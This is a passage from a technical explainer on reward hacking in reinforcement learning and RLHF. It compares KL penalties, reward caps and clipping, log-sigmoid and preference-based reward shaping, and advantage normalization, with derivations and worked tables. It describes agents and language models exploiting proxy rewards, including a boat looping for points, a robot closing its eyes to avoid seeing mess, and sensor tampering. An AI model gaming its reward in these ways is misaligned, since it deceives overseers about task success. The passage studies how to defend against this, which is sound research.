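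*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared KL penalties of several strengths with a constraint that keeps the policy to responses resembling the reward model's training data, however far those are from the initial policy. With this constraint, the gold score kept rising at KL divergences where it had already begun to fall under the penalties.

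How high could the frontier go? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit for an idealized case. They assume that the gold rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the starting policy chooses among responses without regard to reward. A standard inequality then bounds the gain $\Delta$ of any policy with KL divergence $K$, for every positive number $t$:

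$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

Setting $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ gives the tightest bound, $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. At 2 nats, no method can gain more than two standard deviations, and doubling that limit takes 8 nats.

A second limit comes from the preference data. If the reward model learned from $M$ comparisons, the policy can't reliably pick out a better response than the best of those that appeared in them. Combining the two limits gives

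$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is a suitable answer to a new prompt. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one invites reward hacking.

The tests of the dependence on data used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, slightly more than $\log M$ (99.0%) and much more than $\sqrt{M}$ (80.3%). Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy and involved no RL training.

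The second limit matters for these defenses because they add no preference data. Shrinking or discarding high scores might help a policy use its data better, but in this model it can't raise the limit set by the data.

### Speed and destination

Another way to separate speed from destination is to fit a curve to the whole run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did so in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They describe the pass rate $R_C$ after an amount of compute $C$ as

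$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, and $B$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ describe how quickly the run approaches it. Some methods that led at small amounts of compute had lower ceilings. Many popular adjustments, including the choice of advantage normalization, mostly affected speed, but more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The runs used math problems with checkable answers, so the measured pass rate was close to the true reward. With a flawed proxy, a higher ceiling on this curve could mean more exploitation.

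Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether errors in a pass-or-fail grader slow learning or reverse it. In their simplified model of GRPO, the probability $p$ of a bad answer changes at the rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $J$ is the share of correct answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. If $J$ is positive, bad answers die out, and a noisier grader only makes this take longer. If $J$ is negative, they take over. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model writing Python showed the predicted switch when Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the grades.

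The model assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, which isn't true of exploits. Suppose 90% of correct answers pass, 5% of ordinary wrong answers pass, and one particular exploit always passes. The average $J$ is close to 0.85, which looks safe, but training favors the exploit because it passes more often than a correct answer does. A repeatable error can therefore change which answers training ends up favoring, whereas random errors mostly affect the speed of learning.

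### Multiplying every advantage by the same number

The simplest way to suppress high advantages is to multiply every advantage by a constant $c$, such as 0.1. Under plain gradient descent, as in the example of the eight responses, this has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by $c$.

Language models usually train with Adam or a close relative, and there the constant has even less effect. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square. It moves the parameter by

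$$\frac{\alpha\, m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number, $10^{-8}$ by default. Multiplying every gradient by $c$ multiplies $m$ by $c$ and $v$ by $c^2$, so the two factors cancel except for the effect of $\epsilon$. A developer who divides every advantage by ten may see almost no change.

The constant cancels only if it stays the same throughout the run. With the default settings, $v$ reflects roughly the last thousand steps, so shrinking the advantages in a single batch does reduce that batch's influence.

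A KL penalty in the loss changes the picture, because the constant multiplies the reward but not the penalty:

$$c\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = c\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

When the penalty is a separate term in the loss, multiplying the advantages by 0.1 is the same as making the penalty ten times stronger, apart from the overall scale. When the penalty is part of the reward, as is common with PPO, multiplying the advantages scales both and doesn't change their balance. So a constant factor changes the learning speed, the penalty strength, or almost nothing, and a developer could reach any resulting optimum by adjusting $\beta$ instead.

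### What a cap does to the optimum

A cap is different because it changes some rewards more than others. Let $f(r)$ be the reward after capping and $\pi_0$ the starting policy. Training with a KL penalty tries to maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,f(r(y)) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another must gain nothing, so $f(r(y)) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ has to be the same for every response. Solving for $\pi$ gives the optimum:

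$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{f(r(y))/\beta}}{Z}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If all capped rewards lie between 0 and $B$, then $Z$ is at least 1, and no response can become more than $e^{B/\beta}$ times as likely as it was at the start.

Suppose an exploit has a starting probability of one in a million and a capped reward of 1, and every other response gets 0. The table shows how common the exploit is at the optimum.

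| $\beta$ | Maximum growth $e^{1/\beta}$ | Final share of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.07 | 1.6 million | 62% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

The exploit goes from rare to dominant over a narrow range of $B/\beta$, reaching half of all responses when $B/\beta$ equals $\log(1{,}000{,}000)$, or about 13.8. A cap therefore gives little protection unless it is low enough for the penalty strength, and without a penalty nothing limits the exploit's growth.

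The same limit applies to rare honest successes. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared an image generator before and after reinforcement learning on 398 prompts. The trained model solved 20 prompts that the original had missed in 128 tries, and the original solved half of those in 1,024 tries. $B/\beta$ has to be about 7 for a success that occurs once in a thousand tries to become the usual result. A value of 10 would allow that while keeping the one-in-a-million exploit near 2%. But no setting can promote honest responses as rare as the exploit without also promoting the exploit on prompts where it is the only success.

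### When honest responses also reach the cap

So far the cap does nothing that a stronger KL penalty couldn't. With only one rewarded response, halving the cap has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. The difference appears when honest responses earn rewards too. *GARDO* (2025) gives the ratio between two responses at the optimum, which with capped rewards is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{f(r(y_1)) - f(r(y_2))}{\beta}\right)$$

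If both responses reach the cap, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays at its starting value. For example, if good honest responses also reach the cap and have a combined starting probability of 1%, the exploit starts out 10,000 times less likely than they are and remains so at every penalty strength.

To apply the equal-KL test to this example, suppose the exploit scores 10 before capping, the good honest responses score 1, and all other responses score 0. Only the good honest responses have true value.

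| Rewards | $\beta$ | KL divergence (nats) | Exploit | Good honest responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped | 0.1 | 13.8 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |
| Uncapped, all divided by 10 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Uncapped | 0.75 | 4.54 | 38% | 2.3% |
| Capped at 1 | 0.1 | 4.56 | 0.01% | 99.5% |

The last two policies are almost equally far from the start, but the capped one gives a good honest response 99.5% of the time and the uncapped one 2.3% of the time. With the uncapped reward, the share of good honest responses never exceeds 2.9% at any penalty strength, so the cap raises the frontier in this example. Dividing all the rewards by 10 also keeps the exploit rare, but mostly by preventing the policy from learning anything.

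The cap works because it removes the exploit's lead over good honest responses but keeps the lead those responses have over bad ones. A cap of 5 would leave the exploit 4 points ahead of good honest responses, which at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply its odds against them by about $e^{40}$. A cap that is too low would erase real differences in quality, because mediocre responses would reach it too.

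So a cap can change the policy that training ends with if good honest responses earn enough reward to reach the cap, they start out much more common than all exploits combined, and training ends near the theoretical optimum. The first condition fails on prompts too hard for the model, where the exploit may be the only response that earns any reward. The third is uncertain even on easy prompts.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested the third condition on a transformer small enough for them to calculate the probability of every possible answer. It learned 64 single-digit multiplication problems from a pass-or-fail grader that also accepted certain wrong answers. Since accepted answers all earn the same reward, the theory predicts that the wrong ones will keep their initial share of 12.8%. But the problems share the model's parameters, so accepting a wrong answer on one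 problem makes that answer more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely.

When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, the share of wrong answers fell to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer passed on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16%, though individual runs ranged from 2% to 56% and half of them ended below the starting level. At three times the learning rate, this share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. An exploit that works on every prompt can therefore become more common relative to honest responses even when a cap gives them equal rewards.

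## Capping rewards, from Atari to language models

The best-known cap on rewards comes from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) used it for numerical convenience. The paper introduced DQN, an agent that learned seven Atari 2600 games from the pixels on the screen. They used the same network and settings for every game, but the games keep score on very different scales, so during training they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros unchanged.

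### One learning rate for every game

DQN trains a network to predict how much reward will follow each action, and it mostly picks the action with the highest prediction. Larger prediction errors produce larger updates. If one game awards points in ones and another in thousands, the errors in the second game are about a thousand times larger, so a learning rate that suits one game will fail on the other. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), the maximum scores in the standard set of 57 Atari games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball.

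A 2015 version of DQN clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1. Because Atari scores are whole numbers, this has the same effect as keeping only each reward's sign. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) describes agents that still train on clipped rewards, although it reports their real scores.

Clipping also changes the goal. Leaving aside discounting (the usual practice of giving later rewards less weight), an agent with unclipped rewards tries to maximize its total score. With clipping, it tries to maximize

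$$\sum_t \operatorname{sign}(r_t)$$

which is the number of times it gains points minus the number of times it loses them. In Ms. Pac-Man a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, many times as much as a pellet, and both now earn 1. Mnih and colleagues warned that this could hurt performance. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) adds that the agent can't tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, even when the two come from very different situations.

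### What happened without the clip

Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, looked for a way to keep the single learning rate without changing the goal. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the values the network has to predict, and trains the network on the standardized values. Whenever $\mu$ and $s$ change, every old prediction would change with them. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the weights $W$ and offset $b$ of the network's last layer:

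$$W_{\text{new}} = \frac{s}{s_{\text{new}}}\,W, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{s\,b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{s_{\text{new}}}$$

This also limits the damage from one enormous value. If each new value gets a weight of 1 in 10,000 in the running statistics, no standardized value can exceed 100, however large the original was. The limit applies only to the size of an update, so a strategy that scores a million points is still valued at a million.

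Clipping was a fairly crude fix even for the numerical problem. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the typical gradient size in each game. Without clipping, these sizes spanned more than six orders of magnitude across 95% of the games. Clipping reduced the span to almost four, and Pop-Art without clipping reduced it to less than two.

On 32 of the 57 games, the Pop-Art agent scored at least as well as the clipped one. On a scale where 100% is the gap between random play and a human player, the median difference was only +0.4%, but the mean was +34%. Scores on individual games changed a lot in both directions. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent treated ghosts and pellets alike, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and ends the level. The clipped agent shot at anything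 that moved, which earned more over a whole game. Both agents largely ignored rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away, and in this game clipping happened to compensate for that.

The researchers wanted to maximize the game score, so the score was the true reward in these experiments. The clipped reward was a proxy they had introduced themselves, and it led to worse play on some games, such as Ms. Pac-Man.

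### Compressing predictions instead of rewards

Later agents handle large values in another way. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3, which used one configuration on more than 150 tasks and was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a hand-designed sequence of lessons. It relies on a function that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers of either sign:

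$$\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

This turns 10 into 2.4 and a million into 13.8. In its simplest use, a network learns to predict the compressed number, and the agent applies the inverse function to recover the original scale. To predict rewards and total future rewards, DreamerV3's network assigns probabilities to a set of exponentially spaced values, and the prediction is their probability-weighted average on the original scale.

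Because of that last step, the compression gives no protection against exploits. Suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed 100 points and a 10% chance of 2,000. DreamerV3 would value the gamble at 200 and prefer it. If the designer instead replaced the reward with its symlog, the guaranteed option would be worth 4.6 and the gamble 0.76. The CUDA project that put speedups on a logarithmic scale also transformed the reward itself.

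DreamerV3 also divides its returns (the totals of future reward) by the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles, if that distance is greater than 1. Hafner and colleagues chose percentiles so that a few outliers wouldn't shrink the other returns. An exploit that occurs in fewer than 5% of attempts therefore hardly changes the divisor, and it keeps its full lead over the other attempts.

### Exploits made of ordinary rewards

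Capping each reward does not stop an exploit that collects many ordinary rewards. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives an example from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race. The trained agent instead circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets and timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the track, the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players.

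No single reward in that loop was unusual, so clipping each one would have changed nothing. The total was only 20% above the human average, so a filter for extreme scores could easily have missed it.

Clipping each step can even create such a loop. An agent that collects a reward $r$ at every step forever, and discounts the future by a factor $\gamma$ per step, values the loop at $r/(1-\gamma)$. Reaching a goal worth $V$ is therefore better than looping only if

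$$r < (1-\gamma)\,V$$

which is, apart from a small margin, the condition in *Reasoning without Regret* (2025). Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 1,000 for finishing the race, each step in the lagoon earns 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The loop is worth 100, so an agent that can reach the finish soon enough should go there. Clipping every reward to 1 cuts the finish to 1 and leaves the loop at 100.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of the field's open problems, noted that designers might have to cap the total reward instead of the reward at each step. *Return Capping* (2025) gives a formula for doing this, which it uses to train risk-averse agents. If $R_t$ is the total reward up to step $t$ and $C$ is the cap, the agent receives

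$$r'_t = \min(R_t, C) - \min(R_{t-1}, C)$$

The agent receives rewards as usual until their total reaches $C$, and after that it receives zero. If $C$ were the best score a boat can get by racing normally, looping would tie with finishing instead of beating it.

Some exploits earn the same reward as perfect honest work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess, so it closes its eyes. The survey concludes that capping rewards can prevent strategies with a low probability and an extreme payoff, but not this one.

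A cap is more useful when the exploit takes effort the agent could have spent on its task. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) considers an agent that makes paperclips and could tamper with the sensor that counts them. Capping the count at 5,000, a high estimate of what the agent could make without tampering, limits the gain from tampering, while the effort of tampering still reduces production. If the agent can already make 4,500 paperclips without tampering, tampering can add at most 500 to the count. It is hard to find a cap that stays suitable as the agent improves, and the paper proposes a way for people to update it.

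### The eight responses with a cap

Language models usually get one reward for a whole response, so capping each step's reward is mostly the same as capping the total. In the example of the eight responses to one prompt, a cap of 1 lowers the group's average reward from 1.6 to 0.475. The table gives the advantages, again without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Response | No cap | Cap of 1 | Cap of 0.7 |
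|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.375 | −0.338 |
| Honest, 0.2 | −1.4 | −0.275 | −0.238 |
| Honest, 0.3 | −1.3 | −0.175 | −0.138 |
| Honest, 0.4 | −1.2 | −0.075 | −0.038 |
| Honest, 0.5 | −1.1 | +0.025 | +0.063 |
| Honest, 0.6 | −1.0 | +0.125 | +0.163 |
| Honest, 0.7 | −0.9 | +0.225 | +0.263 |
| Exploit, 10 | +8.4 | +0.525 | +0.263 |

The cap of 1 reduces the exploit's advantage from 8.4 to 0.525, and the three best honest responses have positive advantages, as they would without the exploit. This is better than multiplying every advantage by a constant, which would have left all seven honest responses with negative advantages.

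But the exploit still ranks first, so without a KL penalty the cap only delays it. Repeating the simple update from the original example brings the exploit to more than 90% of responses after 5 updates without a cap and after 91 updates with a cap of 1.

With a cap of 0.7, the exploit ties with the best honest response, and the two eventually share the probability equally. Choosing that cap requires knowing the best honest score on this prompt in advance, and the cap removes any incentive to write an honest response that deserves 0.8.

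### Where to put the ceiling on a learned score

Choosing a cap is harder with a reward model, because its scores have no natural zero. The standard method of training one, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that people prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the differences between scores for the same prompt matter, so adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt would fit the training data equally well. A score of 5 may therefore be excellent on one prompt and poor on another.

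A fixed ceiling can still help. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO and replaced the reward $r$ with $\min(r, c)$ for several ceilings $c$, including 5. Lower ceilings reduced reward hacking. Raising the strength of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect. It lowered the proxy reward, and a language-model judge preferred the policy's answers more often. This similarity is a reason for caution, because Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping.

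Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a soft ceiling that adapts to the prompt. They start from the goal of making the policy produce responses that people would call good. In terms of the starting policy $\pi_0$, the target is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,P(\text{good}\mid y)^{1/\beta}$$

Training with a reward $u$ and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ leads to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{u(y)/\beta}$, up to a constant. The two match if $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. Wang and colleagues define a good response as one that people would prefer to some reference response, and the Bradley-Terry model then gives

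$$u(y) = \log \sigma\big(r(y) - r_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

This is the log-sigmoid transform. Well below the reference it is almost a straight line, so the reward for improving a bad response is almost unchanged. Above the reference it flattens out and approaches zero. If people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, then at $\beta = 1$, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by 10, compared with 1.01 for the transformed reward. A reward model probably can't reliably distinguish such similar responses, so the factor of 10 mostly amplifies noise.

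For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that".

They then ran what amounts to the equal-KL test, training a small version of PaLM 2 against reward models with 220 million parameters. They used many KL penalty strengths and trained each run for 20,000 steps, long enough to converge. At every KL divergence, the policies trained on the transformed reward beat those trained on the raw reward according to both judges, a larger reward model and a separate language model. Unlike the language model, the larger reward model had been trained on the same preference data as the proxy, so it could share some of the proxy's errors.

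At roughly equal KL divergence, the transformed reward also led to fewer very high and very low scores. Policies trained on the raw reward tended to format answers as lists and to tell users to consult a professional, and the transform made both much less common. These results are direct evidence that a soft ceiling can improve the tradeoff between quality and KL divergence, though the models were small.

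Neither half of the transform worked alone. Subtracting the reference changed nothing, as the theory predicts, because a constant added to every reward on a prompt cancels out of the optimal policy. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference hurt performance. Without a reference, the ceiling sits at an arbitrary score, which is too low on some prompts, where the reward stops rising before the responses are good, and too high to matter on others.

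The transform also helps when there are several rewards. Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another response 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw rewards add up to the same total, but with transformed rewards, training at $\beta = 1$ favors the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8. A huge score from exploiting one measure therefore can't make up for failing on the other.

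### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues propose a similar transform without the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward, has the starting model write $M$ reference responses to the prompt and sets the reward to

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big)$$

This is the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the new response to one from the starting model. It lies between 0 and 1 and rises fastest when the two responses are equally good, which is where training begins. Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should have both properties, because they found low scores safer to optimize than high ones. When they used a version that rose slowly at first and then leveled off abruptly, the model learned less early on and hacked the reward later. Comparing each new response with one response from the starting model worked about as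 well as comparing it with ten.

They compared several methods on Gemma2-2B after one pass through about 33,000 training examples. In the table, $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the running minimum and maximum, and $r_{\text{ref}}^{(0.85)}$ is an estimated 85th percentile of the reference scores. AlpacaEval is a set of test prompts. The win rate is against the starting model, which therefore gets 50%, and is corrected for answer length. In MT-Bench, a judge grades conversations out of 10.

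| Method | Reward used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Unshaped | $r$ | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardized | $(r-\mu)/s$ | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Running clip | $r$, limited to between $\mu-s$ and $\mu+s$ | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | $\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}}^{(0.85)})$ | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Min-max | $(r-r_{\min})/(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$ | 67.0% | 4.88 |
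| Preference as Reward | $r_{\text{PAR}}$ | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The run without reward shaping ended in failure. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one of its policies advised the user to "fuse captivating cosmic threads". When Fu and colleagues continued training for a second pass through the data, the win rate declined in the min-max run but stayed high with Preference as Reward.

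The flattening of the reward near its maximum matters more to this success than the bound of 1. These runs used a KL penalty of strength 0.005, so the limit $e^{B/\beta}$ allows any response to become $e^{200}$ times as likely, which is too loose for the bound alone to explain the result. Suppose a good honest response scores 3 points above the reference and an exploit scores 10 above it. With raw rewards, the optimal policy would multiply the exploit's odds against the honest response by $e^{1400}$. With Preference as Reward, the two responses earn 0.953 and 0.99995, and the factor falls to about 13,000. If the honest response scored 5 points above the reference, the factor would be about 4. The protection therefore depends on honest responses scoring high enough to reach the flat part of the curve. Even there, the exploit earns slightly more, because an increasing function preserves the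 ranking.

### Why the running clip failed

The running clip did no better than no limit. One likely reason is that its window moves with the policy. If scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the window runs from −1 to 1, and an exploit scoring 10 gets a reward of 1. If training then raises the mean to 10, the window runs from 9 to 11, and the same exploit gets the full 10. A response somewhat above the current average always gets more reward than the average, so the policy always has an incentive to raise its scores. If the statistics cover the whole run, the window lags behind the policy and many responses hit the ceiling until it catches up, but this only slows the rise in scores.

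Other results fit this explanation. Standardized rewards, which also measure each score against a moving average, did just as badly. Fixed ceilings helped, and the two log-sigmoid and logistic methods, which compare the policy with a fixed starting model, did far better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a language-model judge looked at two solutions by the policy being trained, and the one it preferred earned 1 and the other 0. The policy hacked this reward faster than it hacked an ordinary setup in which the judge looked at one solution at a time. That reward has the same bounds as Preference as Reward, but the opponent improves along with the policy, so the reward never levels off. (The paper's own explanation is that the judge's preferences depend on more than correctness, and a comparison is an efficient way to train toward those preferences.)

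Min-max rewards reached 67.0% even though their maximum also follows the policy. This may be because the range they are divided by can only grow. If it grows from 2 points to 20, the same difference in score produces a tenth of the difference in reward. That has the same effect as a KL penalty ten times stronger, and a stronger penalty helped in these experiments. Standardized rewards are instead divided by the typical spread of the scores, which doesn't necessarily increase much when the average rises.

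Moving statistics could also do harm by making the value function harder to learn, since the same response earns different rewards at different times. Hafner and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid them. Running the clip with its window frozen at the initial values would test the effect of the moving window directly. Fu and colleagues didn't include that version, so the moving window is a plausible but unproven explanation.

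### Exploitation or an unstable value function?

Fu and colleagues think Preference as Reward helps largely by stabilizing PPO's value function. Large rewards make the value function's targets vary more, which makes its predictions worse. The errors carry over into the advantages, which cause overly large updates. In their runs, the value function's loss was smaller and steadier with Preference as Reward.

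They support this with a theorem that the variance of the total reward is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. With their discount factor of 0.999, that bound is a million, which is too loose to explain anything. The shaped reward arrives once, at the end of the response, and lies between 0 and 1, which gives a much tighter bound of 1/4 on its variance.

GRPO can be used to test the explanation because it has no value function. Fu and colleagues trained four models on a set of conversations about helpfulness, using PPO, GRPO and A2C (a simpler relative of PPO that also has a value function). They compared Preference as Reward with the unshaped reward by measuring how often a language-model judge preferred the policy to the starting model. Two of the researchers agreed with this judge on about 75% of a sample of 200 comparisons.

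With a value function, the gains were often large. When they trained Gemma2-2B with A2C, the unshaped run fell to 40% and the shaped run stayed near 74%. In PPO training of Gemma2-9B, the unshaped policy's win rate dropped to zero. With GRPO the effects were smaller:

- On Llama3.1-8B, the unshaped run fell from about 68% to 52%. The shaped run also declined as its proxy reward rose, but it ended near 62%.
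- On both Gemma2 models, shaped and unshaped runs were fairly stable.
- On Qwen3-4B-Base, the shaped run ended at 81% and the unshaped run at 84%.

Some of the failures under PPO and A2C were breakdowns of training rather than reward hacking in the strict sense. On Gemma2-9B, the proxy reward rose for a while without a matching improvement, and then both it and the win rate collapsed. A policy that was successfully exploiting the reward would have kept it. Preference as Reward therefore helps partly by preventing these breakdowns, which better value-function training might also prevent.

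This explanation is incomplete, because the 10-point difference on Llama3.1-8B appeared without a value function. GRPO may also hide some of the benefit. If every response in a group lands on the flat part of the curve, dividing by the group's standard deviation stretches the small remaining gaps between rewards back to full size.

Some further evidence comes from methods that involve no training. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) uses a shaped reward to steer a model as it generates text. GPT-4 rated the results as at least as good as those from the unshaped reward in 66.8% of comparisons, and at least as good as those from min-max rewards in 69.6%. Because these figures include ties, the method's advantage is smaller than they suggest.

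### Better final checkpoints, similar peaks

The 0.1% and 70.8% figures come from policies given the same amount of training, and the unshaped run had passed its peak long before that point. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a limited effect on the best checkpoint, so stopping the unshaped run at the right time would have produced a policy about as good. They see the method's main advantage as keeping the policy good for longer, so that developers can be less exact about when to stop, and they suggest stopping when the shaped reward levels off. This is useful in practice because developers can't see the true reward.

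Fu and colleagues didn't compare methods at equal KL divergence, so the best evidence that a ceiling raises the frontier is still the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Somewhat oddly, their log-sigmoid transform did very poorly in the later comparison. That comparison used one weak KL penalty and took the final checkpoint, whereas Wang and colleagues tried many penalty strengths. The log-sigmoid also has no lower limit. A response 20 points below the reference earns about −20, compared with almost 0 under Preference as Reward, so a value function still has to fit large numbers. The result was also less bad than the AlpacaEval figure implies, since the policy won 53.8% of comparisons without the length correction and beat the starting model on MT-Bench.

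A method can reach a higher peak when it uses more information than the score. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a sample of responses every five training steps, with labels showing which ones the reward model favored. The language model looked for undesirable habits in the favored responses and described them. A second model then checked every new response against these descriptions, and each match lowered the reward by half a point.

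They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on counseling and on creative writing, and tested checkpoints on outside benchmarks. In counseling, the penalties raised the final score from 3.37 to 3.80 and the best checkpoint's score from 3.69 to 3.92. In creative writing, the final score rose from 54.8 to 60.5 and the best from 58.9 to 62.1. Stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would therefore not have matched the best scores with penalties, though this wasn't an equal-KL comparison either. Without the penalties, about 60% of the counseling replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

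## Advantage normalization

Most training code rescales advantages to a standard size before using them. Developers adopted this step to stabilize training, not to prevent reward hacking, but it also puts a firm limit on how much a single response can change the policy.

### Why developers standardize

As the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, very large advantages can make updates too aggressive, and tiny ones can make them vanish. PPO implementations therefore often standardize advantages over a batch:

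$$\tilde A_i = \frac{A_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the batch's advantages, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The normalized advantages have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, whatever the scale of the original rewards. Small batches give noisy values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which the survey cites as one reason PPO often trains more stably with large batches.

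GRPO applies the same formula to the rewards within each group. Batch standardization divides all the advantages in a batch by the same number, which preserves their relative sizes, but GRPO uses a separate divisor for each prompt, so it also changes how much the prompts count relative to each other.

Both methods use only current responses, unlike the running mean and deviation that failed to prevent reward hacking in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

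### The largest possible advantage

The standardized advantages in a group of $G$ responses add up to zero, and their squares add up to $G$ (ignoring $\epsilon$). Call the largest one $a$. The other $G-1$ advantages add up to $-a$, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal to $-a/(G-1)$. Therefore

$$G \;\ge\; a^2 + (G-1)\left(\frac{a}{G-1}\right)^2 = a^2\,\frac{G}{G-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a \le \sqrt{G-1}$$

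For a group of eight, the limit is 2.65. (Some programs calculate the standard deviation with $G-1$ in the denominator, which lowers the limit to $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$, or 2.47.)

The table shows the standardized advantages in the example of the eight responses, depending on how high the exploit scores.

| Response | No exploit | Exploit scores 1 | Exploit scores 10 | Exploit scores 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
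| Honest, 0.1 | −1.50 | −1.38 | −0.47 | −0.38 |
| Honest, 0.2 | −1.00 | −1.01 | −0.44 | −0.38 |
| Honest, 0.3 | −0.50 | −0.64 | −0.41 | −0.38 |
| Honest, 0.4 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Honest, 0.5 | +0.50 | +0.09 | −0.35 | −0.38 |
| Honest, 0.6 | +1.00 | +0.46 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Honest, 0.7 | +1.50 | +0.83 | −0.28 | −0.38 |
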